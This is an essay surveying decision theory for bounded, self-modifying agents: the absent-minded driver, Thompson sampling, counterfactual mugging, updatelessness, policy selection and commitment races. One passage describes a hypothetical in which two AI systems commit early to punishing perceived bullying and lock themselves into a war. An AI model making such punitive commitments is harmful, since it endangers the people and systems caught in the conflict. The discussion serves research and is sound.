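Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, take the idea of choosing only a starting program to its extreme. In their definition, the environment computes the agent, as the physical world computes whatever runs on a real machine. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Orseau asks the reader to imagine a block of memory somewhere in the world and consider which initial setting of its bits leads to the best expected future.

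Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the memory at time $t$, and let $\Pi^l$ be the set of all initial contents of at most $l$ bits. The best starting program is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^l}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability of the next memory contents given all the earlier ones, $u$ is the utility of what has happened so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of time $t$. The designer chooses only $\pi_1$, and $\rho$ determines the probabilities of the later memory contents. There is no separate rule for choosing again, because any rethinking is caused by the initial bits.

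The formula has no time limit either. The world determines how much the agent can compute, and the agent may be able to increase that by improving its hardware. The length limit applies only at the start, so a small initial program could acquire more memory later. This weakens one reason for specialising. An agent that can add storage as it learns doesn't have to delete old instructions to make room for new ones, although it still has to spend time and effort getting the storage.

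Orseau and Ring's example is a square of cells in the Game of Life. A pattern inside the square serves as the agent's "heart", and the agent earns 1 for every step in which the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, which might require the agent to learn about its surroundings and avoid approaching patterns. Nothing in the square has to represent the goal. The best agent may or may not reason about itself, depending on which works better, so the definition doesn't require it to solve the problem of trusting its own proofs.

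According to Orseau and Ring, only whoever sets the initial program makes a genuine choice. They note that their definition of the best self-modifying agent is uncomputable, even though the agent it defines is computable.

### Who finds the program?

The objection therefore succeeds in principle. For any machine, the best fixed program does at least as well as any agent that chooses again on that machine, and it can do as much rethinking as is useful. But no general method can find this program under the universal mixture, and even with a computable prior, the larger class makes the search much harder. If AIXItl's program takes 5,000 bits, a fair comparison is with the best of about $3\times10^{1505}$ programs. A designer who can't search that class can still write AIXItl, because its instructions are short and don't depend on knowing which of its candidates is best.

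The designer can do better in a class with enough structure. The letter sorter needs only a table, and she doesn't have to know each network's accuracy beforehand, because Russell and Subramanian prove that she can learn the procedures and their qualities from examples. If each procedure is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one with the same run time, and each estimate of quality is within $\varepsilon_q$ of the truth, the resulting sequence falls short of the best by at most $\varepsilon+2\varepsilon_q$. This learning happens outside the agent, before it starts work.

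They leave open what happens when the agent itself does the learning. If its program is too small, they expect it to have no stable best configuration, and the agent to have to plan for a shorter period and "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete". By their definition, a program that rewrites itself this way could still be bounded-optimal.

The definition doesn't count the time the designer spends searching for a program. If it did, she would face the executive's problem of deciding when further search was no longer worth the delay. She has to stop at some point, usually with a program that isn't the best for its machine. The guarantee about the best fixed program doesn't apply to that one, so letting it choose again might improve it, if the rethinking leaves the program enough time to act.

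## When does choosing again do worse than keeping to the first choice?

The proof that choosing again never does worse considers each history separately and assumes that the agent always knows which one it has reached. A small machine often can't know this. After 1,000 cycles with two equally likely percepts, the record of percepts alone takes 1,000 bits. A program without room for that record has to treat many different histories as the same, so if it chooses a policy again, it can't tell which of those histories it is choosing for.

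### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, illustrate the difficulty with a man who sits in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0 to him. The second leads home and is worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

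His policy therefore can't be "continue at the first junction and exit at the second". If he doesn't randomize, he must either exit whenever he reaches a junction, which gets him 0, or always continue, which gets him 1, so he plans to continue.

Then he reaches a junction and thinks again. Under his plan he passes both junctions, so he considers it equally likely that he is at either one. Exiting now seems to be worth

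$$\tfrac12\times0+\tfrac12\times4=2$$

which is twice the value of his plan. But if he acts on this whenever he reaches a junction, he leaves at the first one and gets 0.

The driver may notice the problem and reason further. If he plans to exit at every junction, he can't have passed one already, so he must be at the first and should continue. But if he plans to continue, he could be at either junction, so he should exit, and the argument starts again.

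The driver's preferences have not changed since he left the bar, unlike those of an agent with hyperbolic discounting, and he has learned nothing, because he always knew that he would reach a junction. Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two principles that both seem reasonable. One is to keep a best plan unless your information or preferences change. The other is to maximise expected payoff at every moment, given what you believe then.

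The second principle fails here because the driver reasons the same way at both junctions. He can get the payoff of 4 only by continuing past the first junction, yet under this calculation a driver who always exits has a 50% chance of getting it. This can't happen in the proof that choosing again never does worse, because the agent in that proof can change its action after one history without changing what it does after any other.

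### Leaving it to chance

The driver does better if he can toss a coin at each junction. If he continues with probability $p$, his plan is worth

$$p^2\times1+p(1-p)\times4=4p-3p^2$$

A fair coin gives 1.25, and the best probability is ⅔, which gives 4/3. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, J. R. Isbell showed in 1957 that randomising can beat every deterministic plan only if the agent may face the same situation twice in one run without being able to tell. They call this absent-mindedness. A driver who could use a single bit of memory to record that he had passed a junction would get the full 4.

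Randomising doesn't stop him from wanting to change his plan. If he continues with probability ⅔, he reaches the second junction two thirds as often as the first, so at a junction he believes with probability 0.6 that he is at the first. Suppose he considers continuing with some other probability $q$ from now on. He expects

$$0.6\,(4q-3q^2)+0.4\,(4-3q)=1.6+1.2q-1.8q^2$$

Keeping to a ⅔ probability of continuing gives 1.6, while changing to ⅓ gives 1.8. But a driver who always continues with probability ⅓ earns only 1 on average.

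If he then reconsiders the new plan in the same way, he changes it again. In general, a driver whose plan is to continue with probability $p$ prefers $\tfrac23-\tfrac p2$ once he is at a junction:

| Planned probability of continuing | Value in the bar | Preferred probability at a junction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 5/12 |
| 4/9 | 1.19 | 4/9 |

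Each change halves the distance between the driver's probability of continuing and 4/9. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, shows that continuing with probability 4/9 is the only plan this driver would never want to change. Its expected payoff is about 0.15 lower than the best plan's, so an agent that insists on a time-consistent plan can do worse.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, describe a version in which the driver consults a program at each junction. He can carry out its answer, or erase the program and install one that always continues with a fixed probability. If the original program uses ⅔, the calculation above favours every replacement with a probability between 0 and ⅔. A replacement that continues only 1 per cent of the time looks better by about 0.012, but in the bar it is worth only 0.04. The one program that would survive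 every such offer is again the one that continues with probability 4/9. (The paper gives 5/9 at this point, which is the probability of exiting.)

### Is it really a paradox?

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but they deny that there is any inconsistency. In their view, he can decide only what to do at the junction where he is. He should treat his behaviour at the other junction as fixed and realise that any reasoning that convinces him here would convince him there too.

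With the ⅔ plan, exiting is then worth $0.6\times0+0.4\times4=1.6$. Continuing is worth

$$0.6\left(\tfrac13\times4+\tfrac23\times1\right)+0.4\times1=1.6$$

The driver gains nothing by departing from the plan. Rubinstein calls a plan that passes this test "modified multiselves-consistent", because the test treats the driver at each junction as a separate self. Rubinstein reports that the best random plan passes the test in every decision problem of this kind.

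The test doesn't help a driver who can't randomise. If he plans to continue and assumes he will do so at the other junction whatever he does now, exiting now still seems to be worth 2, and continuing is worth 1. Piccione and Rubinstein say that the example is strongest when the driver can't randomise, and that a rational agent needn't have a random device. A deterministic program has the same problem because it can't randomise either.

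Clearly bad plans can also pass the test. In an example from Rubinstein, an agent picks one of two passwords and later has to repeat it, without remembering which it picked. Repeating "left" correctly is worth 1, repeating "right" correctly is worth 2, and a mismatch is worth nothing. "Left both times" passes, because changing only one of the two choices produces a mismatch. An agent that chooses a whole plan in advance picks "right both times" and gets 2.

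Itzhak Gilboa instead models the driver as two independent agents, either of whom may reach the first junction. The ⅔ plan is the only equilibrium in which both follow the same rule. In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. The average payoff is then 2, which no single driver can achieve. Joseph Halpern has the driver assume that he is at the first junction whenever he reviews his plan, which also makes the ⅔ plan stable. Piccione and Rubinstein object that a driver who has just confirmed his plan could equally well be at the second.

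These proposals all lead to the ⅔ plan, for different reasons, and Piccione and Rubinstein say they are still confused about how to resolve the paradox. A designer who compares whole programs by expected payoff doesn't need to resolve it. Among programs that can randomise but can't remember, the best one continues with probability ⅔ and never reconsiders.

### When a new plan can replace a memory

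An agent that forgets can sometimes do better by choosing again. In another of Rubinstein's examples, the agent sees which of two chance events has happened. It can then stop and take 2, or go on and choose left or right later, when it will have forgotten which event happened. Its best advance plan, worth 3 on average, is to stop if it sees the first event and, if it sees the second, to go on and choose right. But once it sees the first event, it would rather go on and choose left. If it can change its plan and remember the change, it does better than the best advance plan.

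The new plan takes the place of the missing memory, because "choose left" is all the agent needs to know later. Piccione and Rubinstein make a similar point with two officers, one who can see the battlefield and one who commands the artillery. The first may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the second, but he can send an order to fire.

Choosing again helps here only if the agent remembers its latest choice, and Rubinstein points out that the standard model includes no assumption about whether it does. He adds that the question doesn't arise if the agent is never absent-minded and never loses information about a chance event, because a plan is then best at the start exactly when the agent would never want to change it later.

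A machine with little memory may not be in this class. If it has 40 memory states and receives the same percept 41 cycles in a row, it must be in the same state in at least two of them. It can't tell those two cycles apart, so it is in the driver's position.

### Tests that take several cycles

An agent that remembers everything can still lose by changing its mind partway through an experiment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, gives an example in which an agent can either collect a small reward in every cycle or follow a path that brings no reward for many steps and may then lead to a large one. If the agent turns back before the end, it learns nothing, because all the environments it considers possible look the same up to that point.

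Suppose the path has ten steps and the agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a reward at the end. In each cycle it draws one of the two hypotheses at random, according to their probabilities, and does what would be best if that hypothesis were true. To reach the end it must draw the hypothesis that there is a reward ten times in a row, which takes about 11 billion cycles on average. If it keeps each hypothesis for ten cycles instead, it reaches the end after 100 cycles on average.

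Drawing a hypothesis at random and acting on it is called Thompson sampling, after a method for simpler problems that Thompson published in 1933. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, adapt it to environments of any kind:

1. Draw an environment at random, with probabilities based on the history so far.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
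3. Return to step 1.

The effective horizon is the number of cycles that contain all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discount weight. If each cycle multiplies the weight of rewards by 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the effective horizon is 44 cycles. The algorithm gradually reduces $\varepsilon$, so the agent commits itself for longer as it gets older.

Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero, provided that the true environment is on the agent's list, which can be infinite. If an environment on the list overstates the rewards, the agent tends to discover this when it follows that environment's policy and earns less than predicted. Following the policy of an environment that understates the rewards may not reveal the error, but the agent keeps drawing better environments from time to time, and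 then it earns more than the first environment predicted.

This guarantee doesn't limit the agent's total losses. If one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, no learner can be sure of avoiding the wrong door. Leike and colleagues therefore add the condition that an agent can recover from its mistakes, in the sense that switching to the best policy after any amount of bad behaviour recovers almost all of the value as time goes on. If the discounting also meets some conditions, the agent's average loss per cycle shrinks to zero.

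They don't prove that drawing a new environment in every cycle fails. An earlier proof by Ortega and Braun also covers this method, but only for a finite list of environments and under two strong assumptions. The thesis suggests that drawing every cycle might achieve a stronger guarantee, under strong assumptions about discounting, but calls it very inefficient in practice. These claims are compatible because a guarantee about the distant future still holds for an agent that takes 11 billion cycles to finish a test.

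Commitment can also make the agent do worse, as in another example from the thesis. A test takes two steps, and in the true environment there is nothing to find. After the first step the agent would do best to turn back, but it has committed to the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, this lowers its value by at least 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent makes this mistake less and less often but never stops completely.

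A compromise is to commit only while exploring. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, estimates in each round how much it could learn. If it could learn enough, it explores for a whole effective horizon. Otherwise it follows the reward-maximizing policy for one cycle and then decides again. Its average shortfall shrinks to zero if the effective horizon grows slowly enough.

An agent using exact re-selection never abandons a test in this way. Each step along the path leaves fewer unrewarded steps, so if walking to the end was the best policy at the start, it stays the best until the agent gets there. But the agent may never start walking, like the one in the earlier example that always played safe.

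An agent can be right, by its own prior, not to explore. The thesis describes a row of 101 levers. The first always pays slightly less than 1, say 0.99. One of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. An agent that maximises expected reward pulls the first lever every time, and over 100 cycles earns 1 less than if it had always pulled the best lever. An agent that uses Thompson sampling tries about half of the other levers before it finds the best one, and earns about 50 less. That figure assumes the agent drops a lever after one failure. The algorithm as stated would lose more, because it would keep pulling a useless lever until the effective horizon ended.

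### Keeping a hypothesis until it fails

The conservative agent in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* avoids this problem by dropping its optimistic hypothesis as soon as a percept contradicts it.

If the list of environments is finite and deterministic and contains the true one, the conservative agent eventually acts as well as possible in every cycle. The paper also bounds how long this can take. With $N$ environments and a discount factor of $\gamma$, the number of cycles in which its value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best is at most

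$$N\,\frac{\log\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\big)}{\gamma-1}$$

With eight environments, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=1$ (out of a possible 10), an agent that lives forever goes through at most 184 such cycles. The bound holds because a hypothesis can mislead the agent only shortly before a percept contradicts it, and each contradiction removes at least one environment from the list.

The paper proves that the most optimistic hypothesis remains the most optimistic until a percept contradicts it. Until then, the liberal agent, which reconsiders in every cycle, can switch only to an equally optimistic hypothesis, so it does not hop between hypotheses forever without collecting anything.

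The agent also cannot keep postponing its reward. Suppose its hypothesis predicts a future worth 1 and correctly predicts no reward in this cycle. Because of discounting, the remaining future must be worth $1/0.9$ in the next cycle, and whatever hypothesis the agent adopts then must predict at least that much. No future can be worth more than 10, and the predicted value would pass that limit after 22 cycles without reward. Before then, either the agent earns a reward or a percept contradicts its hypothesis. The paper says that its results extend to the liberal agent but leaves out the proof.

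In random environments, the paper covers only agents that reconsider in every cycle. An environment can then stop being the most optimistic one even if no percept has contradicted it. The agent drops an environment when it gives the history less than $z$ times the probability that the best-fitting environment gives it. If the agent starts with $N$ environments, the chance is at least $1-z(N-1)$ that its value eventually stays within any chosen distance of the best value. For eight environments and $z=0.01$, this chance is at least 93 per cent.

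So changing hypotheses often isn't harmful in itself. The agent on the ten-step path fails because it changes them at random, whereas the liberal agent always has a reason to finish what it started. But the liberal agent has to compare all its hypotheses in every cycle, while the conservative agent only has to check whether its current one still fits. None of these results takes the agent's computation into account.

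### Paying for each choice

Suppose the agent loses $c$ in reward each time it ranks its policies, perhaps because the environment keeps running while it computes. In the earlier ten-cycle example, choosing in advance was worth 6 and choosing again in every cycle was worth 9.6. The second agent ranks its policies nine more times than the first, so it does worse when $9c > 3.6$, or $c > 0.4$. Only the ranking after the first reward can change its policy, so an agent that ranks again only then does better than choosing in advance whenever $c$ is below 3.6.

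There the agent learns everything at once. If conditions keep changing, a policy may instead get slowly worse, and the agent has to decide how often to replace it. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agent lives for 100 cycles and each ranking costs 0.5. A newly chosen policy earns 1 in its first cycle and 0.01 less in each cycle after that, until the agent ranks again:

| Cycles between rankings | Number of rankings | Total reward after costs |
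|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 74.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 88 |
| 10 | 10 | 90.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 88 |
| 50 | 2 | 74.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 |

Choosing once and choosing in every cycle both give 50, while choosing every tenth cycle gives 90.5. If a policy loses $d$ per cycle, the best interval is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2c}{d}}$$

which is exactly 10 here. The square root means that the agent should choose only twice as often if ranking becomes four times cheaper.

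An agent that chooses again at fixed intervals wastes effort when nothing has happened and reacts late when something has. It could instead rank its policies only after a surprising percept, much as the conservative agent does. This rule would also have kept the driver to his first choice, because reaching a junction doesn't surprise him.

But noticing a surprise takes computation too. Suppose each cycle has a 1 in 10,000 chance of presenting an opportunity that lasts only for that cycle and is worth 50 points to an agent that notices it. Looking for it lowers the agent's score by 0.02 points and brings in 0.005 points on average, so the best program never looks. Once the opportunity has appeared, another policy in the class would gain the 50 points, so the program chosen at the start is no longer the best one. It was still the right choice, because an agent that looked in every cycle would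 lose 0.015 points per cycle on average.

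## What if others can predict the agent's policy?

Even an agent that remembers everything and can compute without using time or other resources can do worse by choosing again than by fixing its policy in advance, if others can predict that policy. The proof that choosing again never does worse in expectation relies on the assumption that the environment responds only to the agent's actions. In a *policy-dependent environment*, rewards also depend on what the agent would do after histories that may never occur. For example, a client may pay a builder in advance only if she expects him to finish the job once he has the money. If she knows that he will reconsider at that point, she won't give him the contract because she can't count on him to finish.

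### The counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest being who can predict what the agent would do in any situation, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for \$100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent \$10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the \$100 after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

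$$\tfrac12\times10{,}000-\tfrac12\times100=4{,}950$$

and a policy of refusing is worth 0. After tails, paying costs \$100 and refusing costs nothing.

In Nesov's version, the agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed. To compare the two rules, suppose instead that the agent's prior already includes the game. An agent that chooses in advance picks "pay when asked" and gets \$4,950 on average. An agent that re-selects picks the same policy before the toss, but after tails it ranks the policies again and refuses to pay. Omega foresees this and gives it nothing after heads, so it averages \$0.

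This has nothing to do with limits on length or time. If we join "pay" and "refuse" as in the argument for Bellman's principle, with the switch after tails, the formula values the result at

$$4{,}950+\tfrac12\,\big[0-(-100)\big]=5{,}000$$

But the joined policy refuses when Omega asks, so its actual value is 0. The formula leaves out how switching after tails affects the reward after heads.

A symmetric version of the game removes the impression that an agent that pays after tails is being generous to a version of itself that doesn't exist. Suppose Omega asks for \$100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays \$10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays gains \$9,900 every time. An agent that re-selects refuses on both sides, because paying now can't change what it would have done on the other side, so it always gets nothing.

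The prediction doesn't have to be perfect either. If Omega is right with probability $q$, paying in the original game is worth $5{,}000q-50$ and refusing is worth $5{,}000(1-q)$. Paying is better whenever $q$ is above 0.505.

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent that follows either of the two best-known decision theories refuses to pay. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, and evidential decision theory also counts what the action is evidence for, but under both, heads has no weight once the agent knows that the coin landed tails. An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, pays. It follows the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior. The policy can still react to what the agent learns, but the agent never ranks the policies again under its new beliefs, so UDT is a form of advance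 choice.

The best advance choice depends heavily on the prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a second being, No-mega, who gives \$10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability $p$ and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is the better policy only when

$$4{,}950\,(1-p)>10{,}000\,p$$

which means that $p$ must be below about 0.33. An updateless agent that thought No-mega more likely than this would refuse even while Omega was standing in front of it.

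### A coin that the agent can compute

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of π. An even digit counts as tails and an odd one as heads. An agent with unlimited computation knows the digit, but a bounded agent that hasn't worked it out yet can only give each side a probability of ½, which makes paying worth \$4,950.

If the agent then computes the digit and finds that it is even, paying is worth −\$100. Its own thinking has removed the uncertainty that made paying attractive, without any new percept, so whether it pays depends on when it fixes its policy.

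A designer can face the same choice if she can't compute the digit but is writing a program that will be able to. Making the program pay is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins \$10,000 if the digit is odd and loses \$100 if it is even. She should accept that bet, so her program must pay the \$100 when the digit is even, however easily it can compute that.

In the mathematical version, if the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would do in the impossible case where it is even. Omega might do this by feeding the agent's program a false result. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use the term "logical counterfactuals" for reasoning about such cases. They consider it a promising direction for decision theory, along with choosing whole policies instead of single actions.

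### Choosing with earlier beliefs

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes a way for a bounded agent to fix its policy before it knows too much. The agent gets its probabilities for mathematical statements from *logical induction*, which treats probabilities as prices in a market where programs trade on those statements. The method sets prices so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits at limited risk. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses the $10^{100}$th digit of π as an example. Nobody can compute that digit, but a reasoner can give each value from 0 to 9 a probability of one tenth and revise this if it finds a pattern.

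Demski's agent makes its decision in three steps:

1. It runs the logical inductor for $f(n)$ stages, where $f(n)$ is much smaller than $n$.
2. It uses these early beliefs to estimate the value of each policy, and picks the best one. A policy here is a program that takes the beliefs from stage $n$ and returns an action.
3. It runs the inductor on to stage $n$ and gives the results to the chosen policy.

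If $B_n$ stands for the beliefs at stage $n$ and $U$ for utility, then, leaving out some technical details,

$$p^*=\arg\max_p\;\mathbb E_{f(n)}\big[\,U\mid\text{policy}=p\,\big],\qquad \text{action}=p^*(B_n)$$

With $f(n)=\log_2 n$, an agent that thinks for a million stages picks its policy after 20. It occasionally picks a policy at random instead, to find out whether it has misjudged one it would otherwise never try. The set of policies also has to grow slowly, because if it contained too many badly estimated policies, the top-ranked one would usually be overrated.

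In the mathematical mugging, the agent pays if computing the digit takes more computing power than the inductor has at stage $f(n)$, because the agent then chooses its policy while odd and even both still seem possible. By stage $n$ it may know that the digit is even, but it still pays because its policy ignores that information.

The method also handles a version of Newcomb's problem that is difficult for powerful agents. A predictor puts \$1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing \$1,000. The agent can compute for longer than the predictor, so by stage $n$ it can work out whether the closed box is full. At that point, taking both boxes always gains the agent an extra \$1,000, but a predictor that expects the agent to take both leaves the closed box empty. If $f(n)$ is early enough, the predictor can work out which policy the agent will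 choose, and the agent doesn't yet know the prediction. The agent then picks the policy of taking only the closed box and gets the \$1,000,000.

Under policy selection, an agent sometimes refuses to pay. In XOR blackmail, a predictor sends a letter demanding money if exactly one of two things is true: a disaster is about to happen, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. If the disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening and the letter demands \$1,000, an agent whose policy is to pay gets the letter only when there is no disaster, and loses \$990 on average. An agent whose policy is to refuse gets the letter only before a disaster, and pays nothing. The disaster is equally likely under both policies, so the agent chooses to refuse.

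Demski thinks policy selection fails on a problem called Troll Bridge. Staying on this side of a bridge is worth 5 and crossing safely is worth 10. If the agent crosses only because it is trying out a random policy, a troll blows up the bridge and crossing is worth 0. The agent can reason that if it had proved by stage $f(n)$ that crossing is worth 0, it would choose not to cross. It could then cross only at random, and the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing is worth 0 would therefore make crossing worth 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can now prove outright that crossing is worth 0, so it stays where it is and gets 5. A slower $f$ only delays this, because the agent eventually finds the proof as long as $f$ keeps growing.

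Demski hadn't checked this argument in detail. In a comment, Paul Christiano doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the market's initial wealth wanted to cross. Demski replied that this trader would lose its money as soon as the inductor proved that crossing was bad, but agreed that the proof needed more careful checking.

### How early is early enough?

Demski calls policy selection "a dirty trick", partly because it offers no guidance on choosing $f$. If $f$ grows more slowly, the agent pays in muggings with easier digits, but it also ranks its policies using cruder beliefs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the digit is equally likely to take 50, 500 or 5,000 stages to compute. A ranking made at stage $s$ is sound with probability $1-5/s$, and otherwise produces a worthless policy:

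| Stage at which the agent picks its policy | Chance of a sound ranking | Chance that the digit is still unknown | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 100% | \$2,475 |
| 100 | 95% | 67% | \$3,135 |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 33% | \$1,642 |
| 10,000 | 99.95% | 0% | \$0 |

Stage 100 is the best of the four here. If every digit took 5,000 stages, stage 1,000 would be better, and if every digit took 50, only stage 10 would earn anything. To choose the right stage, the agent would need to know what kind of problem it will face, and finding that out may require the thinking it is trying to postpone.

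Commenters suggested ways around this. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide immediately what to do about them. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor for it to recognise a mugging. Richard Ngo proposed adding a level, so that the agent uses its beliefs at stage $f(f(n))$ to decide how to use those at stage $f(n)$. Martín Soto replied that an extra level gives more protection against learning too much, but also means the most important decision is made at the least informed stage. In his view no rule can work in every case, because the agent would already have to know which information it should let itself use. People can still look for rules that suit the problems they expect. Demski, too, preferred to start from human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about.

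Policy selection is only partly updateless, since the agent learns from its first $f(n)$ stages. *Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether an agent can be fully updateless about mathematical facts. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes one design that isn't. Its agent stays uncertain about which logical theory is true, when it should have stayed uncertain about what particular computations return.

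The agent also cannot change its policy after choosing it. The policy may be sophisticated enough to compute what other policies would do and copy them, but nothing guarantees this. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without undermining its earlier choice, but he doubted that policy selection would lead to one.

### The race to commit

Unlike Omega, other agents might change their behaviour to gain an advantage over the agent, and then the timing of a commitment matters even more. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) gives one driver, Alice, a payoff of 0 if she keeps going and the other swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other doesn't, and −10 if they crash. The other driver moves first but can predict her perfectly.

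If Alice decides after seeing his move, she swerves whenever he keeps going, because −1 is better than −10. He predicts this and keeps going, so she gets −1. If she has committed to keep going whatever he does, he predicts that and swerves, and she gets 0.

Both drivers can reason like this. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who care only about consequences have a strong reason to commit before they learn much about each other. Whoever commits first controls the other's behaviour, as when a driver in Chicken throws out the steering wheel. An agent can lose the race even if the other hasn't committed yet, by thinking about what the other will do before making its own decision. It may then foresee a commitment to which its best response is to give in.

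If both drivers throw out their steering wheels, they crash. In Kokotajlo's more detailed example, two AI systems each resolve, after thinking only briefly, to punish anybody who bullies them, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. If they have 100 units to divide, and one counts any offer below 50 as bullying while the other counts any offer below 60, their minimum demands add up to 110. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war that neither wanted.

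One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to commit wisely. He presents his claims as tentative and isn't certain the problem is big. He says he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad he couldn't really bind himself.

Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) turns this into a general criticism. An agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information can respond better to its situation, but others can exploit that dependence. The agent can't avoid this tradeoff by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, others can exploit it too, and if it doesn't, the agent has decided without using what it learned.

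Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in a comment that this misrepresents updatelessness. An updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said his argument already allowed for this. The agent still has to use its prior to decide in advance which information its actions should depend on, and it can decide wrongly. Two updateless agents with different priors can also choose policies that clash.

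Yudkowsky's point answers the charge that an updateless agent must be afraid to learn, but Soto's reply is harder to dismiss for a bounded agent. The policy the agent commits to is the best available according to its own prior, but it may still do badly if that prior leaves out the other driver's real strategy. Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* also concedes that UDT lacks the conceptual tools for coordination among several agents. He had once hoped that an updateless agent could choose a policy that gives others a reason to cooperate.

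An agent can make a commitment less useful to the other side by being hard to predict. A commenter on Soto's post points out that committing helps only if others can predict the agent better than chance. An agent could base its choice on random numbers or obscure details of its past, which even a much more powerful opponent couldn't anticipate. Being unpredictable helps against exploitation, but it would be a mistake in the counterfactual mugging, where the agent gets the \$10,000 only if Omega can tell that it would pay.

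### Commitments that can change

Many rules fall between never updating and always updating. One proposal in the same discussion is for the agent to update on the results of its own computations but not on its observations. This agent would pay after a real coin toss but refuse once it had computed the digit of π. It would give up the expected \$4,950 in the second case, but would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto objected that the line between the two kinds of information isn't sharp, and that other agents might still gain by committing before they compute.

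Macé and colleagues focus on possibilities that the agent hadn't thought of when it committed. Suppose some drivers are "crazy" and keep going no matter what Alice would do. Her options are then:

| Alice's policy if the other driver keeps going | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy driver |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 |

If the other driver is crazy with probability $c$, committing to keep going is worth $-10c$ and swerving is worth −1, so she should commit only if $c$ is below 0.1. But suppose it has never occurred to her that a driver might be crazy. She commits to keep going, expecting the other driver to swerve, and realises that he might be crazy only when he doesn't.

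A *closed-minded* agent ignores the discovery and crashes. An *open-minded* agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given what it is now aware of, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. If Alice decides she should have given crazy drivers a probability of ½, not swerving would have been worth −5, so she swerves. She is correcting the prior from which she made the commitment, not treating the other driver's move as evidence that he is crazy, as she would in ordinary updating.

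A normal predictor can exploit this by driving straight on, because he knows that she will then think of crazy drivers and swerve. She gets −1 against a driver who would otherwise have swerved. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, an agent can't both follow the best policy under its corrected prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They define one version of open-mindedness for each aim and prefer the one that follows the best policy, because refusing to be exploited here means crashing into every crazy driver.

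In the LessWrong discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a commenter objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that the agent loses no expected value according to the prior it now thinks it should have had. That is correct, but the objection still applies if the other driver can choose what Alice becomes aware of. Macé and colleagues accept that an open-minded agent may sometimes want to make itself closed-minded, for instance because open-mindedness takes more computation or because others find a simple, fixed policy easier to predict.

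Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that a fully updateless agent with a broad prior may hardly learn at all. Suppose its prior gives probability ½ to Earth, where it will meet Omega, and ½ to a "Lizard World", whose inhabitants reward agents that would refuse Omega on Earth. Paying is worth half of \$4,950, and refusing is worth half of the lizards' reward. If that reward is more than \$4,950, the agent refuses on Earth even after it is certain that it isn't in Lizard World. Solomonoff's prior, the source of the universal mixture's weights, gives some probability to many strange worlds of this kind.

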